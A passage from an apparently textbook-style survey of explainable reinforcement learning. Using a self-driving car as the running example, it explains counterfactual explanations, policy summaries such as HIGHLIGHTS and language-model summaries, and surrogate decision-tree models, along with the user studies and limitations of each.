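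However, the car's estimates can be wrong even when the chart has high fidelity. If the car has badly underestimated the danger of going faster, the chart will show a crash bar that is too small. The chart also shows only what the designer chose to reward, so it would not show that the car expected more speed in the next lane because of a slow lorry.

### Counterfactual outcomes

People who find bars of expected reward too abstract may prefer to watch what the other action would have led to. COViz, the method Amitai and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this possible. It needs the trained agent and a resettable simulator, and at every state in a run it does the following:

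1. Ask the agent for its best action and its second-best action.
2. Force the car to take the second-best action.
3. Let the agent drive normally from there, and record the path over k steps.
4. Return the simulator to the original state.
5. Take the best action and continue the run.

At the end, the program pairs each recorded alternative with what the car actually did from the same state. The viewer sees both in one short video. The agent's car is green, and a red rectangle showing the alternative starts on top of it and moves away as the paths separate. Amitai and colleagues set k to 7 steps for the highway, because with fewer the paths would not have had time to separate, and with many more, later decisions would affect the result more than the one the viewer asked about.

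The researchers chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but it may not be the one the passenger has in mind. Someone who expected the car to brake learns little from a video of it changing lane in the other direction. The algorithm can also use the worst action or one that the user selects, though the researchers left these options for later work. Another limitation is that the videos show consequences but not the agent's reasons. If the green car ends up in the right-hand lane and the red one ends up going faster, the viewer has to infer that this agent prefers that lane to a higher speed. In the user studies, people judged agents' preferences about equally well from these videos and from reward bars.

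The method's main weakness is that its second step changes only one action. In the lorry example, where idling is the second-best action, COViz would force the car to idle for one second. The agent would then resume its policy and pull out. The viewer would see two cars make the same manoeuvre one second apart and might conclude that the decision hardly mattered. But the passenger probably wanted to see the car stay behind the lorry.

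Amitai and colleagues ran into this when they looked for good states to show people. They first tried states with a large gap in Q-value between actions, which would seem to be the important ones. The paths came out almost identical, because a large gap also gives the agent a strong reason to undo the forced action as soon as it can. They therefore compared the ends of the two paths instead:

Importance(s) = |V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

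V is the agent's estimate of the return from a state. This score favours states from which the two paths lead to clearly different situations. It helps choose what to show, but it doesn't help a passenger who asks about a particular state where the car corrects itself at once. The researchers suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future versions. That would keep the paths apart for longer, but the video would show less of what this agent would do and more of how some other driver behaves.

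A single pair of paths can also mislead the viewer if other drivers behave partly at random, because it shows only one way the traffic might have developed. Saulières has worked on a related method that shows the best, worst and most probable futures for an action, which gives a better idea of the range of possible outcomes.

### Explaining a decision by where it leads

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain an agent's behaviour from a given state by the intermediate states it is heading for, which they call strategic states. For a robot crossing a room, one such state would be reaching the door.

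The method collects the states that the agent could reach from its current state within a fixed number of moves. It links these states in a network where the distance from a state s to a neighbour s′ is −log f(s, s′), and f(s, s′) is the probability that the agent goes from s to s′ in one step under its policy. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest route between two states is the one the agent is most likely to take.

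Next, the method groups states that the agent is likely to move between, whether or not it takes the same action in them. Within each group, it looks for strategic states, which lie on many of the likely routes out, and avoids choosing several that are close together. In one test, an agent had to cross four connected rooms on an 11 by 11 grid. The program was not given the locations of the rooms, but its groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors.

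A second test used two agents in a game with a door and a key. One had learned with the door locked and the other with it unlocked. From states early in the game, the explanation for the first agent pointed to facing the key and later to picking it up. For the second, it pointed to facing the door and then going through it. Individual moves, such as a left turn, would have shown this difference much less clearly.

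These explanations fall between local and global. They depend on the current state and cover only what is within a few moves of it (six in the game with the key). But they describe a stretch of behaviour and do not explain why the agent chose one action over another. In the four rooms, where the program could include every state, the same calculation described the whole policy.

Luss and colleagues also used the method for global explanation in their 2022 user study. They trained participants' attention on two agents in a small version of Pac-Man, one that had learned to eat food and one that had learned to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations and had to say which agent each one described. The researchers analysed 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, after removing five likely duplicates. Participants did significantly better with strategic states than with rules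 from a decision tree. They rated fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the others. However, every question offered the same two agents, and the study had no group without explanations. It therefore shows that strategic states can be easier to understand than rules for this task, but provides little evidence of how well they explain a single decision.

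The method needs much more computation as it looks further ahead. With five actions and eight moves, there could be up to 390,625 sequences to follow. In the small Pac-Man game, the actual number of states grew as if there were only two or three actions per move, because the player and the ghost often return to the same squares. A highway car has continuous positions and speeds and almost never returns to exactly the same state. Luss and colleagues left such environments for future work.

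### Changing the state instead of the action

A counterfactual state is as similar as possible to the real one, except that the agent would have chosen a different action in it, whereas COViz keeps the state and changes the action. The passenger might be told, "If the lorry had been 30 metres further ahead, the car would have stayed in its lane." From this the passenger learns what the decision depended on, as with a saliency map, but also how much it would have to change for the agent to choose differently. Anyone with access to the agent can easily check the explanation by giving the agent the new state and seeing what it does.

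Finding a good counterfactual state is harder than checking one. For a table of numbers, a program can try small changes until the agent's choice switches, as long as it rules out impossible traffic such as two cars in the same place. Images are harder. Saulières describes a method by Olson and colleagues that first encodes the image in a way that leaves out information about the choice of action. A second network then rebuilds the image to fit a different action. In one example from Ms Pac-Man, the agent had moved right and the method had to produce a similar image in which it would move left, but the result did not contain Ms Pac-Man. The agent may well have chosen "left" for that image, but the image is useless as an explanation because the situation could never arise in the game. A later method by Huber and colleagues produced a more believable image, with Ms Pac-Man on the left side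 of the maze.

Until recently, researchers used counterfactual states only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes. The paper implements several of these methods for self-adaptive systems, which adjust themselves to changing conditions while they run. To explain why a system made a decision, the methods produce a similar situation in which it would have done something else. An operator can compare that situation with those the system meets in practice, which isn't possible with a counterfactual state from a maze.

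### States that nobody examined

Even with all of these explanations for a single lane change, the passenger would learn little about what the car would do in other states. In the example, the car moved right because of a two-point difference in crash risk. On an empty road, that difference would shrink and the values for speed and lane would also change. The passenger could not work out from the reward bars for the busy road which action would then have the highest total value.

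Knowing what an agent depends on in one state is not enough to predict how it will act in others. The students who saw the saliency maps could tell that the overfit Breakout agent relied on the hint pixels, but no map from those games could show how it would play without them. Similarly, the pattern in one image of the Breakout tunnel did not hold when the same tunnel appeared elsewhere.

Someone who correctly predicts an agent's next action may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. For this reason, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 participants to identify which goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Their confidence was a very poor guide to whether they were right. Similarly, a passenger who feels sure how a self-driving car behaves after one convincing explanation could easily be wrong.

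Examining more states would help, but the choice of states affects how useful the explanations are. Some of the states that Amitai and colleagues sampled at random from ordinary driving revealed little about the car's preferences. For those states, people who saw only the videos or only the reward bars did worse than chance.

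## Summarising a policy by showing selected behaviour

A summary of a driving agent's policy has to replace hours of footage with a few well-chosen clips. Random clips of highway driving would mostly show the car keeping its lane, and the first few minutes of a recording would show only the situations that come up early.

Amir and Amir (2018) proposed HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. They compared its summaries to the highlight videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, except that a policy summary should include important moments whether the agent handles them well or badly.

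### How HIGHLIGHTS works

The algorithm needs a simulator and an agent with Q-values. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the lorry example, moving left had a Q-value of 7.84. If accelerating into the lorry had a Q-value of −3, the importance of that state would be 7.84 − (−3) = 10.84. On an empty road, where every action leads to a similar future, the importance would be close to 0.

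HIGHLIGHTS builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. At every step, calculate the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary has room, add the state. If the summary is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one already there, and remove that one.
3. Save a clip around each chosen state, with the states that led up to it and some that followed.
4. Wait a fixed number of steps before choosing another state, so that the clips don't overlap.
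5. Stop after a set number of runs and show the clips that remain.

Amir and Amir ran 50 games for each summary and kept five clips of 40 states each, with a gap of at least 50 states between choices.

The most important states may all be alike. In Pac-Man, for example, they could all show a ghost about to catch the player. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. The new state replaces that one if it is more important and is otherwise left out, so a less important state of a different kind can keep its place. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that represent them.

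### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played a version of Ms Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. For comparison, they also saw summaries made from the first clips of a recording or from random clips.

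| Summaries compared | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the first method in the row did better. For example, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 78% chose correctly with HIGHLIGHTS.

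The first clips did so badly because they were misleading. The best agent took more risks early in the game, so some participants concluded that the ghosts would soon catch it. Random clips came closer to HIGHLIGHTS. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In the second, it had an advantage for all three pairs.

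HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. That clip led them to the right answer, but a single event could just as easily have misled them about a good agent.

Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

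These experiments tested whether people could recognise the more skilful player. But someone buying a self-driving car often needs to distinguish between cars that drive equally well but have different priorities.

### Two measures of importance

Later researchers often used a different formula, which Amitai and Amir credit to Huber and colleagues (2020):

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

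The two formulas can rank the same states in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Q-values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10, 9.8, 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| State B | 6, 3, 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

In state A, the car might be closing in on a lorry. Changing lane or braking would work almost equally well, but accelerating would be disastrous. In state B, no action is disastrous, but one is clearly better than the others. A summary with room for only one clip would show A under the original formula and B under the later one.

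A clip of state A shows whether the car avoids a serious mistake, which may not be very informative if the car is competent. A clip of state B shows what the car does when it has a strong preference, which is more likely to reveal its priorities. Amir and Amir also recognised that their formula becomes less meaningful when an agent has many actions, because the worst may be one the agent would never choose. The second formula avoids this problem, but it gives state A a very low score even though the wrong action there would lose the car 8 points.

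Both formulas give a score near 0 if every action is equally bad. If a car can no longer avoid a crash, the final second before it would therefore look unimportant. The decision that mattered came earlier, and a clip of it might end before the crash.

The formulas also assume a short list of separate actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that earlier summary methods depended on this assumption. If a car could turn its steering wheel to any angle, the second-best angle would be a tiny fraction of a degree from the best one and worth almost the same, so the second formula would give every state a score of nearly 0.

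### Frequency and interestingness

Frequency sampling draws states at random from the agent's traces, regardless of their importance, so situations appear about as often as the agent meets them. Septon and colleagues used it as the alternative to HIGHLIGHTS in their highway study. Such a sample represents ordinary driving fairly but is likely to miss unusual events. If one state in a hundred is a near-miss, a sample of five has only about a 5% chance of including one.

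In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio combined frequency with several other reasons to show a moment:

| Basis for selection | Moments selected | Highway example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | States the agent visits very often or very rarely | Steady driving, or being boxed in on all sides |
| Certainty | States in which the agent nearly always takes the same action, or in which its actions vary | Braking behind a stopped car, or choosing between two open lanes |
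| Value | States that the agent values at least as highly as any that can follow, or no more highly than any that can follow | An open road, or being stuck behind a lorry |
| Sequence | The most likely route from a low-value state to a high-value one | Getting from behind the lorry to the open road |

Most of these need only counts from the agent's history and its estimates of value. To measure certainty, for example, the program counts how often the agent took each action in a state and calculates

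evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

where p(a) is the share of times it took action a, and N is the number of actions. An agent that always takes the same action scores 0, and one that takes all its actions equally often scores 1. A car with five actions that moves left half the time and idles the other half would score 0.43.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 types of summary on three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. The first agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third lost 10,000 points instead of 200 if it died in the river, so it learned never to enter the water and never finished the first level. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, each of whom saw six types of summary for all three agents.

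One question asked where each agent spent most of its time. The numbers below measure how far people's answers were from the truth, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference:

| Moments shown | Well-tuned agent | Cautious agent | Water-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Infrequent | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
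| Certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| One of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Summaries of uncertain moments gave people a very accurate idea of the cautious agent but a poor one of the well-tuned agent, while summaries of infrequent moments did the opposite. This makes it hard to choose a selection rule, because the best rule depends on how the agent behaves, which is what the summary should reveal.

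Showing both extremes of one kind of moment was often safer than showing only one, because clips of only favourable or only unfavourable moments gave people false ideas of the agents' abilities. People who saw all six kinds of moment in one summary gave reasonable answers about where the agents spent their time, but had the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio considered these people's overall understanding poor and suspect that the variety confused them. Half of the clips also showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse than they were.

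No type of summary gave people an accurate idea of where the water-avoiding agent needed practice, but this result was partly due to the scoring. The researchers treated the places where a frog died as the correct answer. This frog never died in the river because it never went in, so a participant who correctly answered "the river" would have been marked wrong.

### Choosing clips that teach the policy

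Machine teaching treats the viewer as a learner who tries to work out the agent's policy from the clips, and looks for the set of clips from which that learner could best reconstruct the policy.

The method needs a model of how people learn. One option is imitation learning, in which the learner expects the agent to act in a new state as it did in similar ones. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers which rewards would explain the agent's behaviour and predicts what an agent seeking those rewards would do.

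Suppose the first clip shows the car pulling out from behind a slow lorry. An imitation learner already predicts that the car will do the same behind the next slow lorry, so a second clip like this adds little. A clip in which the car stays behind the lorry because another vehicle is approaching would be more informative, since it corrects a wrong prediction. HIGHLIGHTS cannot select clips on this basis. Even the DIV version checks only whether two states are alike, not whether the viewer could already predict the agent's action.

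Machine teaching relies on a model of how viewers learn that may not match how real people learn. Saulières describes research in which people's reconstruction of a policy depended both on their own mental model and on the model used to create the summary. Someone who tries to infer the car's goals may need different clips from someone who only remembers what it did.

### Deciding when to take over

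In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) argued that what a summary should show depends on what the user has to decide. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) applied this idea to people who supervise an agent and can take control from it. In their model, the person drives for h steps after taking over and incurs a penalty c for the interruption, so taking over is worthwhile only if it improves the expected return by more than c.

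Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lane for no reason on an empty road. If the car does this often, a summary designed to reproduce the policy should include it. But these lane changes affect neither safety nor travel time, so the supervisor has no reason to intervene and doesn't need to see them. A buyer who finds needless lane changes unpleasant would want to see them.

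The researchers proposed three ways to score a candidate summary:

| Aim | Score, averaged over driving kept aside for testing | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | Var(Q from summary) / Var(Q from all data) | Lower |
| Reproduce Q-values | (mean Q from all data − mean Q from summary)² | Lower |
| Reproduce actions | log P(agent's action in the state) | Higher |

The first two scores use two groups of networks, one trained on all the recorded driving and the other on the summary alone. Within each group, the mean is the average estimate and the variance measures how much the networks disagree. In the first score, high variance in the group trained on all the data marks a complicated situation, and a good summary should lower the second group's variance in such situations. The third score uses a model trained on the summary to predict the agent's actions, so it is a form of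 machine teaching with an imitation learner.

Menkes and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for a good summary, because there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five episodes from a thousand, too many for a computer to try them all. The algorithm starts with random sets of episodes. In each round, it keeps some of the best sets, combines episodes from pairs of good sets, and adds new random sets.

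The third score was tested on a highway-driving agent with a deliberate flaw. The agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over from the agent. Five of the ten questions had a correct answer. Among 160 participants, those who had seen the high-scoring summary did significantly better (p = 0.02).

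The result shows that the choice of clips affects how well people decide when to intervene. It is weaker evidence that this decision needs its own selection rule. The third score rewards a summary for predicting the agent's actions in all kinds of states, including harmless ones on an empty road, and the experiment had no group that watched HIGHLIGHTS. The main support for such a rule is still the argument about the empty road.

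In a small pilot study, people who saw a collision in a summary tended to match it with other scenes that contained collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. A supervisor might therefore learn from such a clip that the car crashes, but not in which situations it is likely to crash.

### Summaries in words

Viewers of clips have to find the patterns themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave that task to a language model. They ran each agent for 50 episodes in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds, and used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into text, such as "move forward". The language model received this record, the reward so far at each step, a description of the task, and instructions to look for recurring behaviour.

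The model wrote ten summaries for each agent. Another program converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the ten lists. Summaries close to the average tended to be general, while those far from it contained more specific details, so the researchers chose the summary with the median distance from the average.

In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended the method to longer recordings. If a recording is too long for the model to read at once, the program splits it into parts, and the model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. They used this for two agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, bringing the total to nine agents.

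Some of the resulting descriptions would be hard to infer from a few clips. One agent could see only a 3 by 3 area and had to find a key and unlock a door. The model wrote that this agent followed the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. It wrote that an agent with a wider view tended to turn towards the nearest key or door.

To check the model's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. They divided all the summaries into points and scored a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. Across eight agents, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average. The students also judged the points in the model's summaries that they had not mentioned, and the summaries' average precision was 83.9%.

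These results are good, especially since they came from GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that was already old when the final paper appeared. But the experts followed instructions very similar to the model's, which probably made their summaries more like the model's. They had also seen only two minutes of behaviour, so they could confirm that a statement seemed right but not that it held across 50 episodes.

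The full summary of the agent with the wider view, included in Admoni and colleagues' 2025 paper, contains mistakes that a reader could not detect. It refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50 (70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode). It also suggests that the agent has a limited range of vision and would benefit from a wider one. The researchers had asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision and told it that the agent might see only part of the grid, which may have encouraged this conclusion.

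### Does preference show understanding?

In the user study of SySLLM, 192 participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video with 20 clips. They rated the written summary higher on all eight questions, including those on clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it.

A second task tested their understanding. Each participant received either written or video summaries of three agents, and had to match each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the short-sighted agent, however, people with written summaries were significantly more confident.

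The strong preference for text is therefore not evidence that it helped people understand the agent better. The matching task was fairly easy to pass with partial knowledge, because one of the agents acted at random and the distractors behaved differently from the agent in the summary. People might have done better with one of the formats on a harder test, such as predicting the agent's next action.

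Some participants preferred the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the language model had access only to the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not its Q-values or network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. People who watched the video could make such a guess themselves, but would be more likely to realise they were guessing.

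People can also understand an explanation better without strongly preferring it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how teams of agents coordinate their tasks. On average, the 20 participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate diagrams of each agent. They showed only a limited preference for the new summaries in their ratings, possibly because the older diagrams looked like familiar flowcharts.

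### What summaries hide

A summary of important moments leaves out most ordinary driving. If a car brakes slightly too often, each instance reduces the expected return only slightly, so the Q-values remain close together and HIGHLIGHTS rates these moments as unimportant. A passenger might still find the braking the most irritating thing about the car.

The clips also don't show how often anything happens. Five near-misses in a summary could mean that the car has one on every trip or that the algorithm found the only five in its recordings. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and a note on why each clip was chosen. These additions still would not reveal a rare event that never occurred in the recordings.

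Clips also do not show why an agent acts as it does. The three highway agents could make the same lane change for different reasons. A viewer could sometimes work out the reason from several clips, and researchers have tried adding local explanations to the clips. Separate summaries of two agents may also fail to show where they would act differently.

The most serious omissions come from mistakes in the agent's estimates. Suppose a car has never learned that a merging lorry is dangerous and, when it meets one, gives its actions Q-values of 6, 5.9 and 5.8. The state scores 0.2 on the first formula and 0.1 on the second, so the summary will almost certainly leave it out. The viewer then misses a situation in which the car's mistaken estimates make it dangerous.

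Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that one agent's mistake has less influence. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne propose using human judgement instead in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018). People would program agents for the same task, and situations that many of these programs treat differently from others would be candidates for the summary. If most of the programs slowed down for merging lorries, the summary could include a merging lorry even if the car's Q-values did not mark that situation as important.

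## Describing a policy with a simpler model

A summary made of clips shows what an agent did in a few situations and leaves the viewer to guess the rest. The other route to a global explanation is to replace the policy with something people can read. Such a surrogate model imitates the agent and, unlike a set of clips, gives an action for every state. For the highway car, it might be this decision tree:

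- Is there a vehicle less than 30 metres ahead?
  - No: go faster.
  - Yes: is the left lane free?
    - Yes: move left.
    - No: go slower.

A reader starts at the first question and follows the answers until they reach an action. Each question or action is a node, and the actions are also called leaves, so this tree has five nodes, three of which are leaves.

### Fitting a decision tree to an agent

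Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for producing such trees. It needs a simulator and a trained agent with Q-values:

1. Let the agent drive and collect the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the agent chooses there.
3. Draw a training set from these examples, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
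4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Let the tree drive, collect the states it reaches, label them with the actions the agent would have chosen, and add them to the examples.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the tree that performs best.

Without step 5, the tree would learn only from situations that a good driver gets into. Suppose the agent always pulls out well before it reaches a lorry. A tree that pulls out slightly late ends up close behind the lorry, where it has no training examples. Small errors soon lead to such states. If a tree agrees with the agent 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 13% chance of completing a 40-decision episode without a mistake.

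In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 simple models to trained agents. On basic control tasks and simulated robots, models that also learned from the states they reached themselves did better than those that learned only from the agent's states.

In step 3, the weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

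where V(s) is the agent's estimate of the return from that state. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap between best and worst action that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

Bastani and colleagues proved that counting all mistakes equally can favour the worse imitation. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a prize at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one down a side passage near the left-hand end. The agent walks left and turns into the passage. An imitation that always goes left matches the agent everywhere except at the turn, but wins nothing. One that always goes right differs from the agent almost everywhere, but wins a prize nearly as large as the agent's.

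The weights also keep trees smaller. To match an agent's perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger, an earlier procedure without the weights, needed one with 7,967.

### What fidelity measures

The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π_tree(s) = π_agent(s)}

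where S is the set of states checked, and the term in braces counts 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't.

A high average can hide the mistakes that matter most. Here is an invented example with 10,000 recorded highway states, of which 4% are dangerous:

| States | Number | Tree matches agent | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,600 | 9,500 | 99% |
| Dangerous | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

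A tree with 95% fidelity can be wrong in every dangerous state. If the agent idles in 95% of states, a tree with a single leaf, "idle", reaches that figure. In an extreme case, two of Qian and colleagues' Atari agents each repeated a single action throughout, so every surrogate matched them trivially.

Weighting each state by the difference in value between its best and worst actions reveals the problem. If that difference is 0.2 in ordinary states and 10 in dangerous ones, the weighted fidelity of the tree in the table is only 32%. However, the weights come from the agent's own estimates, so they miss the same dangers as HIGHLIGHTS, those the agent doesn't recognise.

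High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. In a moon-landing game, Qian and colleagues used a decision tree and, separately, logistic regression to imitate one agent. Logistic regression scores each action by a weighted sum of the state's features. The tree matched the agent in 78% of states and the regression in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the agent's reward and the regression 198%. The researchers therefore treat reward as the main measure. That makes sense if the surrogate will land the craft, but a surrogate that lands much better than the agent is misleading as an explanation, because people also need to know about the agent's mistakes.

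### Policy graphs

A decision tree gives the agent's action in a state but not what happens next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a graph that groups similar states and shows the likely moves between groups. Their method works from recorded moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state:

1. Discard any move in which the current policy would choose a different action.
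2. Group the remaining states by action.
3. In each group, calculate how strongly each yes-or-no feature of the state affects the agent's estimate of future reward.
4. Find the strongest effect in any group and split that group by the feature responsible. Repeat until no effect exceeds a set threshold.
5. Count how often the moves from each group lead to each other group, and draw these shares as arrows.

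The effect in step 3 is

I = (average value if "no" − average value if "yes") × √(share of "no" × share of "yes")

and the method ignores its sign when it compares features. Take the states in which the highway car idles, and suppose that half of them have a lorry ahead. If their average value is 9 without a lorry and 4 with one, the effect is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. With a threshold of 1, the method splits the group. The finished graph might then have an arrow from "idle behind a lorry" to "pull out" and another from there to "accelerate".

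Each arrow is an average over its group, and the graph doesn't show how the car got there. Suppose half of the moves from "idle behind a lorry" lead to pulling out, while the other half come from cars stuck beside a long queue. The graph would show a 50% chance of pulling out at every step, which implies that 87.5% of cars pull out within three steps, even though the cars beside the queue would still be waiting.

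Topin and Veloso measured this kind of error in an artificial manufacturing task, where an agent makes parts and combines them into a product. The graph predicted later actions correctly when nothing was random. When combining parts only sometimes used them up, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

The graphs stayed small even as the number of possible states rose from 32 to more than a billion. This task suits the method, though, because many combinations of parts call for the same next step and every feature is already yes-or-no. For the highway car, somebody would first have to convert positions and speeds into yes-or-no features. The 2019 paper had no user study. A later method by McCalmon, Le, Alqahtani and Lee, called CAPS, added natural-language descriptions to make policy graphs easier to follow.

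### Could one readable policy answer every question?

The five-node tree supports the earlier objection that one readable policy could replace several kinds of explanation. A passenger could trace one decision through it, a regulator could read all of it, and a buyer could compare it with another car's tree.

Larger trees are still good for tracing one decision. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader reaches any action after ten questions but must read 1,023 to see the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues assessed these two kinds of readability separately, estimating the first by how long a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the size of the program. Trees did better than neural networks on the first measure, but a compact network could beat a tree on the second. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one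 can always extract the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree.

Comparing two large trees is even harder. They can test conditions in a different order and still give the same action in every state, so a buyer might see differences that have no effect on the driving.

Limiting a tree's size can cost a lot of performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves and compared its average reward with that of the original agent:

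| Task | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing on the moon | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree beat the agent on the moon-landing task, perhaps because the agent had learned details that did not generalise. On the two robot tasks, the tree earned about half the agent's reward. An earlier tree by Bastani and colleagues came close to its agent's score on the running robot, but that tree had 9,757 nodes.

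Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the nodes the policy visited least. They had to check the reward after each cut because some rarely visited nodes were crucial. In a version of the moon-landing task with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90% of the agent's reward. A tree with 120 leaves earned 59%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Results varied widely between episodes, but a much shorter tree can keep most of the performance on some tasks. On others, no short model may be good enough. None of the simple models that Kohler and colleagues tried could solve the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

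A short tree is also no help if the reader can't interpret its tests. The first test in one of the Ms Pac-Man trees by Qian and colleagues is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what it represents. The researchers asked 50 people to work out a tree's action from such numbers, which people can do correctly without learning anything about how the agent deals with ghosts. The printed trees also stop after three levels, but the reported scores come from the full trees.

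Even clear rules can have consequences that are hard to foresee. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node decision tree for a simplified Pong, where a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games. Software that checks logical formulas then found a case where the ball starts near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball can get past it. The fault arises when the rules apply many times in a row, so a reader who checked each rule separately could easily miss it.

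The researchers added one node to correct the fault, and the software proved that the new tree never loses this game. Each check took under five seconds. Trees are much easier to verify than neural networks, but this advantage comes from a computer's ability to analyse the tree rather than a person's ability to read it.

### Imitations and policies learned in readable form

The software found a fault in the tree that the original Pong network did not have. If the tree plays the game, as Bastani and colleagues intended, the fault is real and the check is valuable. If the network still plays and people use the tree only to explain it, the tree shows a fault that the network doesn't have and may not show the network's own faults.

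This problem does not arise if the agent learns a readable policy from the start. *Conservative Q-Improvement*, for example, builds a decision tree during training instead of copying a network afterwards. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also optimises the tree directly, and reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size. A tree trained to imitate may use nodes to copy choices that hardly affect the reward, which training directly for reward does not encourage.

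Readable policies of either kind still leave out the agent's reasons, as with the two cars that keep right for different reasons.

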